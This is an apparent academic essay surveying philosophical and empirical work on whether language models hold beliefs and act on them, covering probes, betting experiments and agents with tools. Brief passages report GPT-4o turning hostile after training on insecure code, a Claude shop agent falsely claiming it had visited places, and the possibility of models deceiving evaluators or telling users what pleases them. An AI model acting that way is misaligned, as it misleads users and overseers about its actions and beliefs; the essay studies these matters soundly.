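Current language models are less direct than this machine. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, cite research in which models played historical figures convincingly while their internal representations of what is true stayed largely intact. A model playing Charles Darwin could therefore output a Victorian error that it represents as false, without malfunctioning. Chatbots also refuse some requests, which looks like keeping quiet. Williams would presumably ask whether the system decided to do these things or its prompt and training simply produced them. A false statement is hard to call a decision unless it serves some project, so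 we also need to know whether these systems want anything.

### Talk without a shared world

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan (2022) imagines that Alice asks Bob, and then a chatbot, which country is south of Rwanda, and both answer Burundi. Shanahan thinks Alice can loosely say that both of them knew this, but that only Bob has a belief about it. He thinks the chatbot's language model knows, at most, that "Burundi" is a likely next word, which is a fact about text, like the fact that "little" is likely to follow "twinkle, twinkle".

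Bob may never have been to Rwanda, and may have learned from a website that Burundi is to its south. Shanahan replies that the argument concerns what a system needs to have beliefs at all, rather than any particular belief. One requirement is the ability to revise beliefs in light of evidence from the world we share. Bob has this ability, even if he has never used it for his belief about Burundi.

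Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, connects this more explicitly with action, saying that the idea of belief is "bound up with behaviour". The paper ranks systems by how comfortably we can speak of their beliefs:

- A bare language model does nothing by itself.
- A chatbot adds software that turns the model's predictions into replies to a user, so it has behaviour.
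- Some systems take images as well as text.
- Others can also retrieve web pages or run code.
- An embodied system controls a robot, or a character in a simulated world.

We need less caution about attributing beliefs at each step. A simple chatbot falls short because we cannot ask it to go and see whether a pot is full of water. Shanahan thinks the word "belief" was first used in situations like this, where someone finds something out and adjusts what they say and do.

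The 2022 paper discusses SayCan, a robot whose language model suggested steps such as finding a sponge, and recommends as much caution about embodied systems as about disembodied ones. The later paper presents its ranking as the earlier one's argument, but the ranking is clearly more generous. SayCan's small repertoire may explain some of the difference. Vogt (2024), in *Do AIs have beliefs?*, cites Shanahan as an example of the view that beliefs are distinctively human. That is too strong even for the 2022 paper, which explicitly allows that a system built on a language model might one day warrant talk of belief.

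Shanahan's scene involves both finding things out and acting on them. Strawson's Weather Watchers can see clouds gather but cannot take shelter, so they have only the first ability. A simple chatbot has neither ability, except in dealing with what its user types, so it is a worse candidate for belief than a Weather Watcher, even though it produces far more behaviour.

### The chat game

Frankish thinks chatbots have a great many beliefs but hardly any desires. He deliberately uses a lenient test, Dennett's version of interpretationism, which requires only that attributing beliefs and desires lets us predict what we otherwise could not.

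To apply the test, Frankish asked ChatGPT 3.5 about the novelist Honoré de Balzac. It answered that Balzac had married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. Frankish then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, and it said no. When he asked where the bride was that day, it said she was also in Berdychiv. Finally, he asked where Sally should go if Balzac is her favourite author and she wants to visit the town where her favourite author got married, and it again answered Berdychiv. Nobody could have predicted these answers by tracing the program's calculations, but they are easy to predict if we assume ChatGPT believes that Balzac married in Berdychiv and that people have to attend their own weddings.

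But beliefs explain actions only together with desires. Frankish sees no reason to think that ChatGPT wants to inform or help anyone, because people want to do so as living, social creatures with needs, and a chatbot has no needs. He compares it to a chess computer, whose moves we predict by supposing that it wants to play chess, but not that it enjoys chess or wants to pass the time. Similarly, he argues, a chatbot wants only to play the "chat game", in which the player receives text and has to respond in ways that people would find informative, truthful, relevant and clear. On this view, ChatGPT named Berdychiv because it wanted to play the game and believed that Balzac had married there and that saying so was a good move.

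On Frankish's view, a chatbot acts when it produces text, but it does not assert, warn or advise. A chatbot that outputs "the food is poisoned" has made a move in a game, and a user who takes this as a warning has misunderstood what the chatbot is doing.

Frankish took the example of Balzac's wedding from Dennett, who found it in Chekhov's play *Three Sisters* and used it to illustrate an opinion, as opposed to a belief. Dennett never forgot the sentence about Balzac and would have bet on it in a quiz show, but it had little to do with anything else he did. Frankish thinks a chatbot's beliefs resemble opinions of this kind, because they guide only talk and do not require much understanding. People can also act on their opinions. Someone who accepts that she should avoid monosodium glutamate, and that a certain brand of crackers contains it, will avoid the crackers. Frankish wrote about chatbots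 without tools, which could not act on opinions in this way.

Frankish considers the objection that a chatbot's beliefs might be about sentences instead of the world. ChatGPT, for example, might believe only that "Balzac married in Berdychiv" is a good sentence to use. He suspects that the two descriptions predict the same outputs and so describe the same pattern. That is plausible for a chatbot, but less so for an agent. If an agent believes only that "this shop is a fraud" is a good sentence to output, we have no reason to expect it to avoid ordering from the shop.

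### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel includes conscious experience among the dispositions that make up a belief, so a system with no experiences could at best be an in-between case of believing. Since we are unlikely to agree soon on which machines are conscious, he proposes the term "belief*" for the same pattern of dispositions without the conscious part. He gives five conditions for a text-only model to believe* a claim, and we can apply them to Frankish's conversation.

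| Condition for believing* a claim | ChatGPT 3.5 on Balzac's wedding |
|---|---|
| It consistently outputs the claim when someone asks directly | It named Berdychiv, but named Paris on another trial |
| It often outputs the claim when it is relevant to something else | It mentioned Balzac when asked which authors had married in Berdychiv |
| It rarely denies the claim or what plainly follows from it, or professes ignorance | It answered that Balzac was not in Rome that day |
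| It commonly draws conclusions that matter to its output, or gets into a state that helps it do so later | It sent Sally to Berdychiv |
| It keeps these dispositions unless it receives new evidence | Frankish did not test this |

The conditions are deliberately vague, and Schwitzgebel says a system need only meet them well enough for the purpose at hand. He judged that the models of early 2025 did not meet them in general. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs, sometimes preferred eggs, and sometimes would not choose. On 11 March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron and gave iron the atomic number 27, then listed the elements correctly and concluded that the answer was cobalt.

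Companies have since replaced both models, so one model's mistake about the periodic table is poor evidence about current systems. Schwitzgebel expected rapid change, and thought that models already gave very stable answers about common knowledge, such as the capital of France. His examples better support asking about belief* one claim at a time. A system whose answers about waffles vary may have no view on them, as many people do not.

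He thinks we will find it hard to avoid talking about belief when we describe robots. Suppose a nursing robot leaves some pills in a drawer and someone moves them while it is away. When the pills are due, it rolls to the drawer, finds it empty, asks whether someone has moved them, and starts to search or calls for help. The natural explanation is that it believed the pills were in the drawer. The robot's speech and movement both support that attribution, whereas we can only compare a chatbot's text with more of its text.

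Schwitzgebel expects people to drop the asterisk eventually, so that "belief" will mean what "belief*" means now. Some researchers already use the word in a similar way. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), for example, uses "belief" as an operational term for measured behaviour and internal representations. But a change in usage would not show that these systems believe anything in the present sense of the word, and Schwitzgebel does not think it would.

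### Representing and acting

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether language models represent the world and whether they have robust dispositions to act. They think beliefs require both.

They are confident about representation. They take five conditions from philosophical theories and argue that language models meet them all:

- Internal states carry information about the world.
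- These states affect what the system does.
- The system reasons with them in roughly the way people reason.
- Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent.
- They result from a process of selection, such as training.

One of their examples is a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a board. The researchers then trained a second program to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's internal activity, and it was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. An Othello game can open with any of four moves. When the researchers left every game with one particular opening out of the training data, the model played those games just as well, so it had evidently not memorised them.

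This is strong evidence that the model represents a board. The question about action matters because this evidence does not show that the model believes anything about the board. Someone who imagines a chess position also represents it.

Goldstein and Levinstein think text can count as action, since a person who could act only by typing could still have beliefs and desires. They cite experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. A version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3 tended to make higher offers if it had previously played the responder. One based on GPT-4 did not, but it demanded less as responder if it had previously been the proposer. This looks like learning from having played the other role, though both models are old and the games were short. Agents that write software are better evidence, because they break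 a large task into parts, test what they have written and change their plans when a test fails.

Goldstein and Levinstein mention several reasons for doubt about agents. An agent's goals come from a user's instructions, and it starts each session with no memory of earlier ones. Training, the developer's instructions and the user's instructions all shape its behaviour, and nothing clearly determines which takes priority.

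The first of these is a better reason to doubt that an agent has desires than that it has beliefs. A courier delivers parcels to addresses that other people choose, and still believes that the parcels are in the van. But the courier has her own reasons for doing the job, and interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together. The lack of memory seems less serious. People with severe amnesia have beliefs, even if they lose them quickly. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar point against the philosopher Grace Helton's view that a state is a belief only if its owner can revise it. A model's parameters no longer change after training, but the model can still respond to new information within a conversation.

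Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious problem, because a small change in wording can produce very different behaviour. One reply is that each conversation involves a different agent with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that the system has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its outputs vary because it does not always say what it believes. If the second reply were right, the system would have something close to the insincerity that Williams's machine lacked. But this reply requires independent evidence of what the system believes, because otherwise it could explain away any contradiction. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the question about action remains open. They expect representationalists to find it easier to settle than interpretationists will, since researchers can inspect everything inside a model but have relatively little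 behavioural evidence.

### Believing to a degree

In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) doubts that the question needs a yes-or-no answer. He suggests treating language models as minimal cognitive agents, which have beliefs, desires and intentions to a limited degree and perhaps few other mental states. He argues that belief is a shallow concept, meaning that we apply it mainly because of what a system does, regardless of what goes on inside it, whereas nausea is a deep concept because it depends on a particular kind of body.

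A common objection is that a language model just predicts the next word. Shevlin answers that we can describe almost any complex system at several levels. A person can be checking whether a room is too hot even though we can also describe how the nerves in their skin respond to heat.

Shevlin also considers the view that a chatbot only plays the part of a believer. When an actor plays an angry man, the character's behaviour makes sense because the actor has real intentions. If nothing in the chatbot has beliefs or intentions, it is hard to explain why the performance is so consistent, especially when the system also searches the web and works with other agents. A sceptic can reply that training on human writing explains the consistency. Shevlin thinks this reply works better for early models, whose tone and personality often changed unpredictably, than for current assistants.

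We should not accept everything a system says about itself, however. Anthropic had a version of its model Claude run a small vending business in its offices. The system claimed to have visited an address in person, and announced that it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. We can discount that statement of intention because we know the system has no body. Such statements are harder to judge when they describe something the system could do.

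Shevlin would ask how far a state responds to evidence, combines with other states in reasoning, and involves feeling, instead of asking whether it is a belief. He cites Egan's treatment of the Capgras delusion as a model. A chess computer's "beliefs" concern only the game, whereas a language model's cover almost everything people write about and, in an agent, can also guide action. But the beliefs a language model picks up during a conversation usually last only as long as the conversation, or stay within one user's account if the system has a memory.

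This is a sensible way to describe the differences, but like Egan's bimaginings, it doesn't let us predict what a system will do next. We would have to know, for example, whether a state that guides an agent's reasoning also guides its purchases.

### What tools change

Fortune reports that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts a user connects ("OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...", December 2026). These abilities remove some objections to machine belief, but not all.

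| Objection to text-only models | Do tools remove it? |
|---|---|
| They can do nothing except output text | Yes |
| They cannot find out how things are (Shanahan) | Partly, since an agent can check a web page or an inbox but not a pot of water |
| They only play a conversational game (Frankish) | Partly, since buying something is not just a move in a conversation |
| They have no needs of their own (Frankish) | No |
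| Their goals come from someone else (Goldstein and Levinstein) | No |
| Small changes in wording change what they do (Goldstein and Levinstein) | No |
| They may have no conscious experience (Schwitzgebel) | No |

People can do things with words, as when a general moves an army by giving an order, so an agent may act even though it only outputs text that other software carries out. It matters more whether the results get back to the agent and affect what it does next. An agent that tries to order a train ticket, finds the train full and books a later one has found something out and changed what it does. This is fairly close to Shanahan's scene with the pot, and the ticket and the money belong to the world we share.

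Tools also weaken Frankish's reason for giving chatbots only one desire. He argues that we do not say people talk just to play the chat game because their talk belongs to a much larger web of behaviour, which we can predict only by attributing many other desires. The talk of an agent with tools belongs to such a web too, though a smaller one. If the agent reads an ingredients list and leaves the crackers out of a shopping order, we could explain this by saying that it believes the crackers contain monosodium glutamate and wants to follow the user's diet. Frankish could still say that the agent's only desire is to carry out instructions, in which case it would have many beliefs about the world but no stake in whether they are true.

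Little is known about how much difference this makes in practice. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), there is little evidence on how memory, tools and action affect these questions.

### Which thing would be the believer

An agent that calls an online shop a fraud and then orders from it seems to be acting against its belief, but only if the same thing produced the warning and placed the order. A company may run one model in a huge number of conversations at once, spread each conversation over several machines, and switch models partway through. Frankish assumes that the believer is a model running on particular hardware, but mentions that it might instead exist only during one chat. Beckmann and Butlin compare several candidates for the believer.

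| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained program in general | It behaves very differently in different conversations, and none of them changes it |
| Physical instance | A piece of hardware running the model | One conversation can use many machines, and one machine can serve many conversations |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation | A user can make its apparent character change completely |
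| Thread | One conversation, even if the model changes | A new model has to build its own internal states from the transcript |
| Instance-persona | The part of a virtual instance in which one character is active | Characters may shade into each other |
| Model-persona | The mechanisms in a model that produce one character, in any conversation | It includes conversations that share no information |

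The philosopher David Chalmers favours the thread, because we seem to be talking to one thing throughout a conversation. His fellow philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks this is an illusion, since little besides the transcript connects one step of the calculation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model carries forward far more than the transcript. When researchers asked Claude to continue a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", an internal feature for "rabbit" was active before Claude wrote any of the second line. That feature then steered the line towards ending in "rabbit". If a different model had taken over after "His hunger", it would have had the same words without the plan, and might have ended the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin therefore think that changing the model probably changes the mind, if there is one.

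Beckmann and Butlin add the two persona views because a model can behave like different characters. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. It then gave harmful or hostile answers to half of a set of unrelated questions, whereas models trained on secure code gave none. Beckmann and Butlin say this happened because the training moved the model towards an "evil" character already available in it.

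They also ran a small experiment on a conversation in which an open model, Qwen 3 32B, had come to present itself as conscious. When they asked it ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then altered the stored traces of its earlier replies without changing the text, and it called itself a "language model" every time. The character evidently depended on something inside the system as well as on the words in the conversation.

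For belief, the most important finding they cite is that the internal signal that marks a claim as true or false can vary with the persona. If that holds generally, the question of what the model believes may have no answer until we specify the persona. But the research on historical figures suggests that merely playing a part leaves this signal largely intact, and so does not by itself give the model a new set of beliefs.

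The evidence for distinct personas is still limited. The main map of them comes from one study of three open models playing 275 roles. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) notes that Beckmann and Butlin call the evidence preliminary, and adds that being able to repeatedly switch on a disposition does not show that one lasting subject has it.

How we should read the inconsistencies above depends on what we take the believer to be. ChatGPT named Berdychiv in one of Frankish's trials and Paris in another. If the believer is the model, it contradicted itself, but if it is the virtual instance, two believers disagreed. Claude's confusion about manganese occurred within a single reply, so on nearly every view it belongs to one believer. The same is true of the fraudulent shop case if one conversation produced both the warning and the order. If one instance investigated the shop and another placed the order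 without receiving the warning, they are more like two colleagues who failed to communicate.

If we took every contradiction as a sign that a new believer had replaced the old one, we could never say that a machine had acted against its beliefs. We therefore need evidence besides the contradiction itself, such as a switch of model or a measurable shift in persona, before we can use a change of believer to excuse an agent that warns against a shop and then buys from it.

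## Whether language models act on what they say

A single order from a shop that an agent has just called a fraud is weak evidence of whether the agent generally acts on what it says, just as a single hospital dinner is for a patient who says the food is poisoned. Researchers who study delusions have mostly had to ask patients and their relatives what happened over the past month. Language models are easier to test because an experimenter can give a model hundreds of cases, ask for a statement and a decision about each, and count how often the two are consistent.

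### One number behind sixteen answers

Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a 15 per cent chance of kidney disease. We offer it a bet that gains 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not. On average the bet is worth 0.15 × 9 − 0.85 × 1 = 0.5 points, so a model that aims for points and acts on its estimate should accept. If the bet gains only 4 points, it is worth 0.15 × 4 − 0.85 × 1 = −0.25 points, and the model should decline. A bet that gains r points or loses 1 breaks even at a probability of 1/(r + 1), which is 10 per cent for the first bet and 20 per cent for the second.

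Smolin and Wilder asked nine models questions like these, using 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model judged whether patients from an American health survey had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read the materials of a social science experiment and judged whether one condition would produce a higher average result than the other.

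For each case they collected 16 outputs: a numerical probability, two rougher judgements of likelihood, and 13 yes-or-no decisions. One decision, such as whether to screen the patient, came without further guidance. The other twelve formed three sets of four. In the first set, the model had to decide whether to take a bet; in the second, whether to act given a minimum probability for acting; and in the third, whether to act given how much worse it would be to miss a real case than to raise a false alarm. Each set used the same four break-even points, from 5 to 33.3 per cent.

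Smolin and Wilder then checked whether a single number per case could account for all 16 outputs:

1. They assume that the model has a degree of belief, z, between 0 and 1, in the claim at issue (for example, that this patient has kidney disease).
2. They assume that each output depends only on z and on chance.
3. They use one group of cases to estimate how each output depends on z.
4. In new cases, they infer z from some of the outputs and use it to predict the others. For example, they infer it from the three judgements of probability and predict the 13 decisions.

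Slightly rearranged, their formula for a decision is:

> log odds of "yes" = β × (log odds of z − log odds of t)

The log odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The threshold t is the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to output "yes" or "no", and β measures how sharply its decision depends on the belief. For the patient at 15 per cent and a bet with a threshold of 10 per cent, the log odds are −1.73 and −2.20, a difference of 0.46. If β is 1, the model accepts the bet 61 per cent of the time. If β is 10, it accepts 99 per cent of the time. If β were 0, it would accept half the time whatever its degree of belief, so the belief would not guide the decision.

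The predictions worked well for the most capable models. When a model had answered two cases differently, the predictions ranked them correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They also accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the outputs. The predictions were much worse for weak models and generally improved with capability.

In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder estimated the formula from two of the three sets of decisions in two of the domains, then used it to predict the third set in the third domain. For the most capable models, the formula still accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. The best models' numerical probabilities alone gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other outputs together.

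They also tried giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, with the stated probability tied to the first and the decisions free to depend on both. This changed the predictions very little for any of the nine models. If a model had one estimate for talking and another for acting, rather like a patient with double bookkeeping, the second number should have improved the predictions. The weak models' inconsistency therefore looks more like noise than the effect of a separate estimate for acting.

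Weak models responded differently to equivalent questions. They often needed a higher degree of belief to take a bet than to act on an instruction with the same break-even point. Smolin and Wilder note that this could be risk aversion. The effect was largely absent in the strongest models.

The degree of belief also depended on the reasoning that a model happened to produce. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason five separate times about each of 30 cases per domain, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences in the reasoning that preceded them. A model's decisions were also easier to predict from probabilities it gave after the same reasoning. For these two models, at least, a good part of the belief seems to form during a conversation, which matters for deciding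 which entity has it.

### Betting against one's own forecast

Other researchers have found models acting contrary to their stated confidence. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three smaller open models, for forecasts on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. In a separate conversation, they gave each model the market's probability and asked it to bet up to $100 of imaginary money. A model that gives an event a 70 per cent chance when the market's probability is 45 per cent should bet on "yes".

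No model chose the side its own forecast favoured more than 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side in a majority of cases. When Pal and colleagues told the models to bet cautiously, by maximising the logarithm of their money, most did worse than if they had not bet. All the models except Gemma 2 9B could do the arithmetic, since they bet on the right side in a warm-up with a fair coin. The sides a model chose under two different betting goals had a correlation of about 0.9, so the bets were not random.

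A second experiment used 400 trivia questions, such as which drink Pope Clement VIII recognised as Christian in 1592. The model could answer directly or use a search tool, and was told in the prompt that the tool was reliable and only for answers it was unsure of. Pal and colleagues scored each model on a scale from +1, if it searched steadily less often as its confidence rose, to −1, if it searched steadily more often. Most scores were positive but well below +1, and two of the open models scored about zero on one measure of confidence. Models often failed to search even when their confidence was close to zero.

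In a third experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A model that acts on its confidence should defend the answers it is sure of and give way on the others. On the same scale, GPT-4o mini scored 0.88 and GPT-4o 0.84, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.56 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, looked for a subtler mismatch. They gave four models 200 cases in each of four medical tasks: diagnosing heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. The model estimated the probability of a condition in one conversation, and in another it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

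Yamin and colleagues do not assume that they know a model's preferences, including how cautious it is. They do require those preferences to depend only on what the model does and whether the patient is ill, not on other details of the case. Without this requirement, we could explain any pattern of diagnoses by the model's preferences alone, for example by saying that it prefers to diagnose heart disease in people over fifty, and we would not need to refer to its beliefs.

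If the stated probability is the belief behind the decision, two things should be true. First, the decision should carry no information about who is ill beyond what the probability already gives. Among patients to whom a model gives a 30 per cent chance of heart disease, those it diagnoses should be no more likely to have it than the rest. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. Similarly, the man's willingness to eat his dinner is a better guide to its safety than his accusation.

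The failures were mostly small. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of about 5 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 set to reason at length, and by 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. The largest failure was on heart disease, where the reduction was 16 per cent across the four models.

Second, as the stated probability rises, the model should move towards decisions that suit a patient who is ill. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed this test, six were compatible with it, and one, Llama on the fever task, clearly failed. Yamin and colleagues stress that passing both tests would not prove that a model has the belief it reports, because a sophisticated enough deceiver could also pass them.

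### Models, tasks or measures

Smolin and Wilder's results look much better for models than Pal and colleagues' do. An obvious explanation is that models improved. Smolin and Wilder's strongest models, from the GPT-5.6 family, are newer than any that Pal and colleagues used, and stronger models in Smolin and Wilder's experiment were more consistent on the same questions. But the two teams tested no model in common, and capability explains only part of what Pal and colleagues found. Across Pal and colleagues' experiments, a model's consistency had an average correlation of 0.51 with how well it did the task and only 0.17 with how well its confidence matched its accuracy, though both figures are imprecise because they come from seven models.

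The tasks differ too. In the betting experiment, the model received the market's probability when it had to bet but not when it made its forecast. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a forecaster at 70 per cent who moves part of the way towards a market at 45 per cent should bet less on "yes" but should still not bet on "no". The prompt's wording may have had a larger effect. The sample prompt that Pal and colleagues print contains one worked example, a bet on "yes", which models may have copied regardless of their forecasts.

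A model's forecasts and bets can also conflict when they come from separate conversations. If the model reasons differently about the same case in each conversation, it may arrive at different probabilities, and its forecast in one may conflict with its bet in the other even though each fits the reasoning behind it. Pal and colleagues would count this as a failure to act on a belief, although the model may not have acted against its own conclusion in either conversation.

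The largest difference is probably in what counts as acting on a belief. Suppose a cautious model considers four patients and a bet that gains 2 points or loses 1, which is worth taking if the chance of winning is above 33.3 per cent.

| Stated probability | Is the bet worth taking? | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | No | Declines |
| 40% | Yes | Declines |
| 60% | Yes | Declines |
| 80% | Yes | Accepts |

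The model takes the wrong side half the time, but its decisions are fully determined by its stated probabilities, with a threshold somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. Smolin and Wilder's main test would predict those decisions very well because it estimates a separate threshold for every question. They would notice the model's caution only when they compared the estimated thresholds with the ones in the instructions.

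For belief to guide action, it seems to matter more that action depends on belief than that it occurs at the right threshold. The woman who refuses £5 to pull the trigger also declines a bet that seems favourable, but we do not conclude that she thinks the gun is loaded. Caution is an ordinary excuse for such a refusal, but it needs independent evidence. Smolin and Wilder provide some, since weak models required more certainty across a range of bets.

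This defence does not apply to the models in Pal and colleagues' other two experiments, where the scores already allowed for any threshold. Those results depend heavily on how one measures confidence. When the researchers measured Llama 3.1 8B's confidence on one set of 1,000 factual questions by how often it repeated its answer over 100 attempts, it defended its answers more often as its confidence rose (a score of 0.64), which suggests that its confidence guides what it does. When they used the probability that it would label its own answer "true", the score on the same questions was −0.89, which suggests nearly the reverse.

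Pal and colleagues accept that their measures may all fail to capture the belief on which a model acts, if it has one. They also think it plausible that models have no such fixed confidence. Smolin and Wilder's results make this second possibility less likely for the strongest recent models, at least on short, well-defined problems. A good way to settle the matter would be to give those models the Metaculus bets, with the forecast and the bet in one conversation and a prompt that favours neither side.

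### Four criteria for a belief inside a model

Economists often use bets to find out what people believe, because people care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model cannot collect its winnings and might not care about them if it could. But researchers can read and alter every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a human brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking inside the model for representations of truth, meaning some internal way of marking sentences as true or false that the model uses to work out its output.

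Researchers usually use a probe, a small program like the one that read the Othello board from a model's internal activity. They train it on sentences they know to be true or false, then test whether it can classify new ones. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether a representation found this way resembles a belief. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

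| Criterion | What it requires | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right about things the model should know | It marks "Paris is the capital of France" as false |
| Coherence | It is logically consistent and survives rephrasing | It treats "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" differently |
| Uniformity | It works in the same way across subjects | It works for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities |
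| Use | The model draws on it, as one draws on a belief, to determine its output | Altering it makes no difference to what the model does |

A probe's accuracy is easy to test but can mislead. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe that classified common facts correctly more than 80 per cent of the time. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probe had evidently detected something that merely correlated with truth in the original sentences. Later probes do better. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that identified true and false statements with 94 per cent accuracy from the activity of a single layer of Llama-3-8B, and concludes that a model sometimes works out the right answer but gives a wrong one.

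That conclusion makes the fourth criterion, use, important. If a model contains the right answer but outputs the wrong one, the information did not guide what the model did. Use is the internal counterpart of action guidance, and Herrmann and Levinstein include it because both everyday psychology and decision theory treat beliefs as guides to action.

To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers change it and see whether the output changes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine someone about to go out in the rain who asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A model that represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true should recommend the umbrella. If shifting that representation towards "false" makes the model recommend the newspaper instead, the model was probably using it as a belief. In a simpler test on real models, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark altered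 the activity that seemed to mark statements as true or false, then checked if this changed the models' answers about whether the statements were true.

Fully testing whether a model uses a representation in the right way is much harder, for the same reason that behaviourists could not define beliefs by behaviour alone. A model that aims to inform people and one that aims to deceive them would both do better with more accurate beliefs, but they would output different things. We therefore need to know what a model is trying to do before we can judge how it uses a representation.

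Mendozza and Søgaard's *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) is the fullest test so far and applies all four criteria. The "heads" are attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. Large models did well on accuracy. Pushing their internal activity in the direction the probes had identified reliably changed the models' behaviour, which is evidence of use. The representations were uniform across subjects when the probes were trained on varied data, but only moderately coherent. Mendozza and Søgaard think this is enough for belief on some standard accounts, such as a minimal functionalism.

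That seems right for a lenient functionalism. Moderate coherence is not a serious objection either, since most people's beliefs are at most moderately coherent. It is still an open question whether the behaviour that changed was the kind that belief in particular should guide.

### Changing what a model outputs from within

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues tracked the competition between two answers while a model reasoned. They asked Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B factual questions, usually after suggesting a false answer. In one example, they cited the BBC for the claim that the capital of France is New York, then asked for the capital of France.

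To measure how strongly each answer was present, they copied the model's internal state at some point in its reasoning into a separate run. There it replaced one word in a neutral sentence that introduced a description. If the model then produced text about Paris, they counted Paris as present in that state. They did this hundreds of times at each point and subtracted the false answer's score from the true one's. A positive figure means that the true answer was more strongly present than the false one.

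| What the prompt contained | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| The false answer, mentioned in passing | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false answer, credited to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false answer, credited to a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false answer, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| The false answer, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

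The figures moved as one would expect of beliefs that respond to testimony. Both models gave more weight to a reliable source than to an anonymous post, and merely mentioning the false answer had a much smaller effect than asserting it. The figures also tended to be positive when a model's final answer was true and negative when it was false.

To find out whether the internal state caused the answer, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took a state that encoded the answer the model had not chosen and added it back at intervals while the model reasoned. They tested this on 100 factual questions and 100 sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. The balance between the two answers shifted in the intended direction in 67 to 85 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the task and the answer they boosted, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Even when the balance shifted, the model may still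 have given its original answer.

A second weakness is that a model can represent New York without taking it to be the capital of France, since even someone who denies that claim has to think of New York. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues try to address this by averaging over all of the reasoning, so that a passing mention counts for little. But repeatedly injecting a state that encodes New York may make the words "New York" more likely without making the model treat any claim as true. The umbrella test is more convincing because the researcher changes one claim and looks for an effect on a different one.

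They also tested whether the models could report on these internal states. After seeing 30 labelled examples, each model had to rate how strongly a given answer was present in its own processing, as low, middling or high. On the factual questions, the models were right 42 to 54 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. On the pronouns, Llama did barely better than guessing. This is some evidence of self-monitoring, but too little for us to rely on what a model outputs about its own beliefs.

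### Belief or acceptance

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that probes cannot distinguish a belief from an acceptance, such as a lawyer's working assumption that her client is innocent. Like beliefs, acceptances influence a system's outputs, can concern any subject, and have to cohere to some extent, so a representation could meet criteria like Herrmann and Levinstein's without being a belief. To tell the two apart, we normally have to watch what happens when circumstances change, because acceptances vary with what is at stake and beliefs mostly do not.

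In the experiment with competing answers, the false answer was strongest in both models when the prompt told them to treat the user's claims as authoritative. Taking a claim as true for the purposes of a conversation is acceptance. If the measure responds more to this instruction than to an encyclopaedia, it is doubtful that the measure identifies belief.

Friedman and Duede similarly argue that a probe trained in a single context would miss any fragments of belief that appear only in other contexts. They also worry that researchers find the concepts they look for. In the Othello-playing model, probes gave very different results depending on whether researchers labelled the squares "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours". A probe for truth might likewise have found "what experts widely believe", which coincides with truth on almost any list of settled facts. Friedman and Duede propose combining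 internal methods with demanding tests of behaviour in many settings.

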